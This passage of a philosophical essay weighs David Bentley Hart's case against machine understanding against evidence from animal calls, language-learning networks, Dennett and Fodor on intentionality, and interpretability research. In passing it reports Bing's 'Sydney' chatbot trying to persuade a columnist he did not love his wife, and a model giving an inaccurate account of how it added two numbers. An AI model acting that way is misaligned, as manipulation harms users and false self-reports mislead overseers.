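Other scientists had doubts from the start. The cognitive scientist Thom Scott-Phillips told Scientific American that bacteria, which signal with combinations of molecules, seem to meet most of the study's criteria. An expert who had supervised two of the researchers told Science Media Centre Spain that the team had no direct information about what the calls mean and had inferred it from context. Some animal call pairs also have a simpler explanation. *Compositionality in human and animal communication* (2025) discusses a Japanese bird that gives an alert call and then a recruiting call, after which other birds mob a predator. The two calls may just be separate messages about the same situation.

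The most damaging criticism is statistical. Wartel, Lind and colleagues (2026), in *Structure without semantics*, replaced the details of context with random answers, so that the calls could not mean anything, and ran the bonobo team's analysis 10,000 times. About 5% of the runs should have produced a significant result, but 34.5% did. When they also kept the gaps in the original data in place, the figure rose to 84.3%. They then shuffled the names of the calls in the real data, and about 26% of the shuffled versions separated the calls at least as well as the true names did. Each combination had only 5 to 18 observations.

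Bonobos may still combine meanings, but this study is not good evidence that they do, so it cannot serve as a counterexample to Hart. *Utterance evolution*, a review from May 2026, three months before the reanalysis, attributes meaningful call combinations to both chimpanzees and bonobos. If better data confirm even one such combination, Hart will have to explain why a system of paired calls is not a step between animal cries and language.

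### Learning grammar from examples

Chomsky's main argument for an innate grammar is that children learn rules for which they hear almost no evidence. By one estimate, less than 0.1% of what adults say to children would reveal the rule behind "Can eagles that fly swim?", yet children follow the rule before they start school. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) examines whether neural networks with no built-in grammar can do the same.

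Researchers trained networks on 10 to 50 million words, roughly what a child hears by the age of five, and most of the text was transcribed speech. They made one version of the text without any of the sentences that directly revealed the rules they meant to test. They then showed the networks pairs such as "Will the man who did read the book leave?" and "Did the man who read the book will leave?" A network got the pair right if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

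On questions like these, transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, scored 55.7% after 10 million words of training and 53.8% after 50 million. Both scores are statistically above chance, but they are poor evidence that the networks had learned the structural rule, because a much cruder model that looks at only five words at a time scored 60.7% and 56.9%. The transformers did better at working out which noun a word like "herself" refers to, improving from 52.8% to 65.1% while the cruder model stayed below 50%.

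Training on far more text improves the results. GPT-2, an older transformer with the same architecture as the one the researchers trained on 50 million words, learned from 40 gigabytes of text and scored 78.7% on the questions. GPT-5.4 scored over 90% on every type of sentence in the test. An innate grammar is therefore not the only way to acquire these rules, although children need much less language to learn them. Yang and colleagues also tried giving small networks a head start, for instance by training them first on nested brackets or by guiding their attention along the structure of each sentence. This improved their grammar overall but did not consistently help with the rules in the test, so a built-in preference for hierarchy may not be what the networks lack.

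Other work suggests that small networks learn something less abstract than Merge. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) used sentences like "Dogs on the donkey play the cello", in which the verb must agree with "dogs" and not with the nearer "donkey". Networks trained first on English text containing such sentences, and then on English text without them, scored 61.5%, compared with 56.0% for networks that never saw any. Starting with German instead gave a smaller benefit, 54.5% against 52.8%. When the researchers gave the same English words different codes in the two stages of training, the transfer failed, apparently because the networks had tied the rule to particular words.

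A network's design also affects which rule it learns. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) describes networks with a stack, a form of memory that returns the most recently stored item first. Some of them showed a clear bias toward the structural rule when turning statements into questions, though they had trained only on ordinary sentences, without diagrams of their structure. The stack gave them some built-in help, because it is well suited to phrases within phrases, but it did not supply a grammar.

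Downes had predicted something like this in his reply to Hart. He said that a neural network that has analysed enough sentences will naturally associate "cake" with "eating" in "Whose cake have you been eating?", however far apart the two words are. He added that it would be surprising to find any element of language that neural networks could not reproduce. GPT-5.4 has largely proved him right about the grammatical rules in these tests. Hart can still point out that every sentence the networks learned from came, directly or indirectly, from people who already had a language. The networks show that a learner can pick up grammar from examples without an innate grammar, but they don't explain where the first examples came from. Their scores also don't settle whether a network means anything by the sentences it gets right, which depends on what a computer is doing when it handles words.

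## The argument from how computers work

Hart argues against machine understanding in about a page of the 2017 review. He says a computer's physical workings contain only a binary notation that serves a large number of mindless functions, and that this notation means nothing to the machine. One person turns thoughts into marks, the machine stores and rearranges the marks, and another person turns them back into thoughts. A book does the same job when someone reads it, and nobody supposes that a book understands its contents. Hart thinks we might as well call the mind an abacus as call it a computer.

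Hart also explains why computers can look like minds. They are such versatile tools that we can mistake our own thinking, reflected in what they do, for someone else's. Hart calls this mistake the Narcissan fallacy, after Narcissus, who fell in love with his own reflection in Greek myth. In an earlier book, *The Experience of God*, Hart pointed out that a camera does not look at pictures and a television does not watch itself. He thought comparisons between thought and computing failed in much the same way.

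Computers are like books in that the symbols they store don't determine their own meaning. The same string of ones and zeros could encode part of a payroll or part of a photograph. But a computer also transforms its symbols, which a book doesn't. A pocket calculator can multiply two numbers that nobody has ever multiplied before, because engineers arranged its parts so that the physical changes inside it match the arithmetic. Hart can answer that the engineers chose the arrangement and that only people care about the product. His argument therefore depends on the claim that whatever computers do gets its meaning from us, and it can succeed even if computers are less inert than books.

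The philosopher John Searle had made a similar case in 1980 with a thought experiment, the Chinese Room. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and the person follows the rulebook to produce answers that read like a native speaker's, without understanding any of them. Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding, since a computer does nothing more than the person in the room does. Many critics replied that the whole system might understand Chinese even if the person, who is only one part of it, does not. Hart gives these critics less to respond to, because he offers no thought experiment and simply asserts that all the meaning is in the programmers and users.

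### Original and derived intentionality

The word "milk" on a shopping list is about milk only because shoppers use it that way. Philosophers call aboutness "intentionality" and say the word's intentionality is derived. On the usual view, a shopper's thought of milk has original intentionality, because it is about milk without anyone having to interpret it. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, describes this contrast as the basis of one of the most influential arguments against the idea that computers can think. The standard reply is that a computer's intentionality is not derived, but Dennett agreed that it is and said that human intentionality is derived too.

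Dennett's main example, in *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), is the coin checker in an American soft-drink machine. When a quarter goes in, the device enters a state he calls Q, which "means" that it has accepted a genuine quarter. Sometimes a metal slug also puts it into Q, and we say that the device has made a mistake. This counts as a mistake because the designers and owners wanted quarters, not because of anything inside the device.

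Dennett then ships the device to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight, thickness, diameter and metal content as an American quarter. The device works there unchanged, but Q now means that a quarter-balboa has arrived, and an American quarter counts as a slug.

Hart could agree with the example so far, but Dennett then applies it to people. He imagines a tribe that uses the word "glug" for an explosive gas they sometimes find in their marshes. The gas has always been methane. A visitor shows them acetylene, which is chemically related, and they call it glug. Dennett asks whether they are mistaken. They know no chemistry, so nothing in their past behaviour or present habits decides whether "glug" meant methane or any gas of that family. He concludes that there is no fact about which they meant. In his view, our thoughts get their meaning as Q does, from their purposes, which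 natural selection gave them when it built us as "survival machines" for our genes.

The glug example shows that a meaning can be unsettled in borderline cases. But the tribe certainly did not mean water, and unsettled borderline cases do not by themselves show that no thought is about anything in its own right. To reach that conclusion, Dennett also needs natural selection to determine what our thoughts are about, as the owners determine what the coin machine's states mean.

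Jerry Fodor, who did much to develop the computational theory of mind, thought that natural selection could not play the part of a designer. In an obituary, Rey (2018) quotes Fodor's reply that selection designed us only in the sense that erosion designed the Rockies, "which is to say that we aren't artifacts and nothing designed us". Natural selection has no preferences, unlike the owners of the coin machine, who preferred quarters to slugs. A commenter on Holbo's post quoted a footnote in which Fodor makes the same point as a joke: "Teddy bears are artificial, but REAL BEARS ARE ARTIFICIAL TOO", since Mother Nature stuffs them.

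Fodor's joke rests on an argument about hearts, which both pump and thump. Every animal whose heart does one has a heart that does the other. A breeder could decide to select for pumping, but Fodor doubted that natural selection, which has no intentions, could favour one over the other. A good reply is that an animal whose heart thumped without pumping would die. This reply works less well for thoughts. Selection favours frogs that eat plenty of flies, but in a frog's pond nearly every small dark moving dot is a fly. A frog that detects dots eats as well as one that detects flies, so it is hard to see how selection could settle whether the frog's brain state is about flies or dots.

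In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) stood by his account. He was surprised that philosophers dismissed it, because biologists agree that our bodies come from a process that tracks the "interests" of genes. Fodor, however, accepted that species evolve. He objected to treating selection as though it really had interests.

Nanay raises a different problem. If our intentionality derives from natural selection, then selection must help explain why we have it. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued that selection only eliminates individuals and does not explain why the survivors have their traits. Suppose a mutation gives an animal a useful trait. Her brother, who lacks it, dies, and she passes it on to her daughter. The daughter has the trait because of the mutation and inheritance, not because her uncle died. The philosopher Karen Neander replied that selection does help explain traits when its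 effects accumulate over many generations. Nanay does not review the whole dispute, because his point is that Dennett's symmetry between people and computers depends on Sober being wrong.

If Fodor is right that nothing designed us, then our thoughts cannot get their meaning from a designer, so they either have it in their own right or have none. Fodor thought they have it in their own right. *Deconstructing Dennett Darwin* (Fodor 1996) argues that the intentionality of minds is quite different from anything in natural selection and cannot be reduced to it. Fodor was still a physicalist. On his theory, roughly, a symbol in the brain means "horse" because horses cause it in a lawful way, and because a cow seen on a dark night could not cause it unless horses did. Consciousness plays no part in that theory, so Fodor is Hart's ally only against Dennett.

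Downes takes the second option. He compares Hart's argument to the Chinese Room and says that his response is "simply to embrace the conclusion" that neither the room nor a human brain has intentionality. Our words and thoughts are associated with other experiences, and Downes thinks that meaning is nothing more than this association. He does not think that the brain is a computer, since he sees no particular evidence that it uses programs or a central processor. But he expects that the special properties Hart ascribes to human beings will turn out to be an illusion.

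The coin machine shows the problem with this, because slugs are associated with state Q just as quarters are. Association alone therefore gives us no reason to call one of them a mistake. Yet people do make mistakes, as Downes accepts when he accuses Hart of several. He could say that a mistake is whatever a community treats as one, and he does say that a word's meaning is how a population uses it. That seems a reasonable account of words, but it is harder to apply to a person alone in the woods who takes a stick for a snake.

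### Hart's concession

Hart saw that Dennett could accept nearly everything he had said about computers. He writes that the argument would usually suffice against a computational model of the mind, but "curiously enough, in Dennett's case it does not." Dennett would freely grant that computers only appear to be conscious agents, and he believes the same is true of us.

This is a large concession. Three pages earlier, Hart had listed the Narcissan fallacy among Dennett's own errors, but somebody who thinks that computers merely appear to have minds has not mistaken a reflection for a person. More importantly, Hart's argument that a computer's meanings come from people works only if people have meanings of their own, and he has to show that they do. His evidence is what each of us finds in our own experience, so the argument from computers is only as strong as the argument from experience.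 He therefore turns at once to his claim that only a conscious mind can have an illusion.

The argument can work without that support against people who already believe that their own thoughts have original meaning, as most people do. Hart later addressed the argument to such people.

### The 2023 essay

In February 2023 Kevin Roose, a columnist for The New York Times, published a long conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had called itself Sydney, declared its love for him and tried to persuade him that he did not love his wife. The conversation prompted Hart's essay *The myth of machine consciousness makes Narcissus of us all* (2023), which the magazine Psyche published on 22 May. Hart repeats the abacus, the book and the "bewitching illusion" from the review, often word for word, but draws a different conclusion, that no computer will ever be conscious and nobody will ever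 upload a mind to one. He adds that we make the mistake in both directions, first seeing our thinking reflected in the computer and then deciding that our thinking must have been computation all along.

In his Chinese Room argument, Searle grants that a computer has syntax (rules for handling symbols by their shape) but denies that syntax could ever produce meaning. Hart denies that the computer has even syntax. He says a program's rules exist only in the minds of the people who write and use it, and that looking for them in the machine is like mistaking the ink, paper and glue of a book for its text. In his view, what happens in the machine is not computation until somebody reads the result.

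Hart is partly right. Nothing in physics makes one voltage a "1" and another a "0", and engineers could have assigned them the other way round. But whichever labels they choose, a computer that checks a program for missing brackets will stop at the missing bracket, whether or not anyone is watching. Some structure in the machine corresponds to the structure of the text and affects what the machine does next. Hart can refuse to call this structure syntax, but he can't say that it exists only in a reader's mind. His claim also makes it even harder for him to rely on Chomsky, because if computation exists only for an interpreter, brains cannot have been carrying out Merge before anyone studied them.

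The essay ends with a warning. Hart writes that printed books, like computers, have no minds, yet movable type still changed the world. He says an algorithm can operate with a freedom that resembles intention without being conscious, and if it began to harm people, it would have no conscience to appeal to. He fears that people may become functions in a machine they can no longer control. This warning does not depend on his theory of meaning, because a powerful system that cannot be reasoned with is dangerous whether or not it understands anything. According to *One to Zero* in The New Atlantis, Hart went on to ask in *All Things Are Full of Gods* (2024) both how we know the world and how we use our answers to build it.

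### Networks that no programmer writes

Hart says that programmers' intentions guide computers, and that a computer's results need only be consistent with its programming. This describes a payroll program well but is less accurate about the neural networks behind today's chatbots. Programmers write the procedure that trains a network, but the procedure sets the billions of numbers that determine what the network does, adjusting them repeatedly to improve its text predictions. Nanay noted in 2006 that this kind of learning was making the standard reply to Searle more promising, because some systems were acquiring impressive abilities that nobody had built in.

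Hart could reply that chatbots learn from an enormous quantity of human writing, so the meaning comes from millions of authors instead of a few programmers, and the image of a mirror fits a chatbot better than a payroll program. But he also says that the whole meaning of a program is in the minds of the people who write and use it. That is hard to maintain for trained networks, because researchers have to find out by experiment what the numbers in them do.

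In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku by building a more readable substitute for parts of it. The substitute breaks the model's activity down into "features", many of them tied to a recognisable topic. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features connected with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin", although the question never mentions Texas. The researchers then replaced those features with the ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". Their method is far from complete, and gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

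The swap is stronger evidence than the labels. If the researchers had only read "Texas" into a pattern of numbers, Hart could say that the meaning came from them. But they correctly predicted what would happen when they changed the pattern, so the model contains something that functions like a thought about Texas. This doesn't settle whether it is a thought about Texas, because state Q also functions reliably, and Hart and Dennett agree that state Q has no meaning of its own.

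One result in the same study favours Hart. When the researchers asked the model to add 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. This explanation came from human writing about how people add and did not describe the model's own process. Much of what chatbots say about their inner lives may also come from human writing.

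In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey tested whether a language model can notice changes to its own internal activity. Lindsey first recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, then added that pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the most favourable settings. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. When Lindsey injected the pattern for capital letters, it reported something to do with loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept.

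A success rate of one in five is low, but it is hard to explain if the model only repeats what people say about themselves, since no human author could have known which concept Lindsey had injected. Some of the model's reports depend on its own internal state, but that doesn't show that it experiences anything. A car's warning light comes on because the oil pressure is low, and nobody thinks the car feels anything. The model's reports are far more flexible than a warning light, and for an illusionist like Frankish there would be nothing to find beyond a sufficiently rich form of self-monitoring. Hart would answer that monitoring is one more function. Both studies measure functions, so neither can settle the disagreement between Frankish and Hart.

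Better performance by computers will not settle the dispute either. A computer that proves a difficult theorem doesn't refute Hart, because he claims that computers don't understand what they produce, not that they can't prove theorems. He could add that the proof means something only to the people who read it. Fodor's doubts were more vulnerable to such results. Rey explains that Fodor thought ordinary computation too local for general reasoning, in which any belief might turn out to bear on any other, and that many people saw the limits of artificial intelligence as confirmation. Artificial intelligence has become much more capable since 2018. Hart's position is safe from such results, but it is a drawback that no achievement by a machine could ever count against it.

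### Dennett and Anil Seth on conscious machines

Dennett thought that a machine with a mind differs from a mindless one in its design, so he saw no reason in principle why engineers could not build a mind. In the 1990s he worked with a group at MIT on Cog, a robot with human-sized eyes, arms and hands. Dennett (1994), in *Get Real*, says that Cog was to have a long "infancy" in which it learned to coordinate its hands and eyes. The team's greatest hope, he says, was for it to talk about its life one day. He warned philosophers not to tell the engineers that Cog would lack "intrinsic intentionality" unless they could show what would go wrong without it, such as the robot blundering about or destroying itself. Hart rejects this test because he thinks a robot could pull a thorn from its finger perfectly well and still understand nothing.

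Dennett was alarmed when machines that talked fluently arrived. In *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, an essay for The Atlantic, Dennett (2023) accuses companies of vandalism for using AI to generate fake people and says that they should be liable for it. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes his claim that these counterfeits are "the most dangerous artifacts in human history", capable of destroying economies and human freedom. He wanted laws against making them. The essay appeared on 16 May 2023, six days before Hart's in Psyche. Both men warned the public against mistaking a chatbot for a person, but Dennett allowed that a later machine might really be one.

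The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts this for non-theological reasons. His January 2026 Noema essay, *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, opens with Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who announced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was conscious. Google dismissed Lemoine for breaching confidentiality, and Seth notes that it did not dismiss him for being wrong. He thinks that we are quick to see consciousness in chatbots because in humans it comes together with intelligence and language. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, also runs on a neural network, but because it doesn't talk, few people suspect it of having experiences.

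Seth argues mainly from the brain, which does not divide neatly into program and hardware as a computer does. The same program can run on many machines, but neurons are living cells whose activity is tied to their chemistry and to the work of keeping themselves alive. Seth thinks consciousness is rooted in that work. The brain constantly predicts and regulates the state of the body, and on his account, feelings such as hunger or fear are how this regulation appears from the inside. On this view, just as a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet, a computer could simulate the regulation and the feelings without having either.

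The rainstorm example assumes without argument that consciousness is not itself a form of computation. If it were, simulating it could produce it, because a simulated calculation is a real calculation. Seth's argument therefore depends on the claim about living bodies, which he presents as a hypothesis that he cannot prove. Biologists and neuroscientists can look for evidence for or against it, for example by finding out which brain activities continue when consciousness is lost. Seth's view also allows for a conscious artefact, if its makers first made it alive or nearly so.
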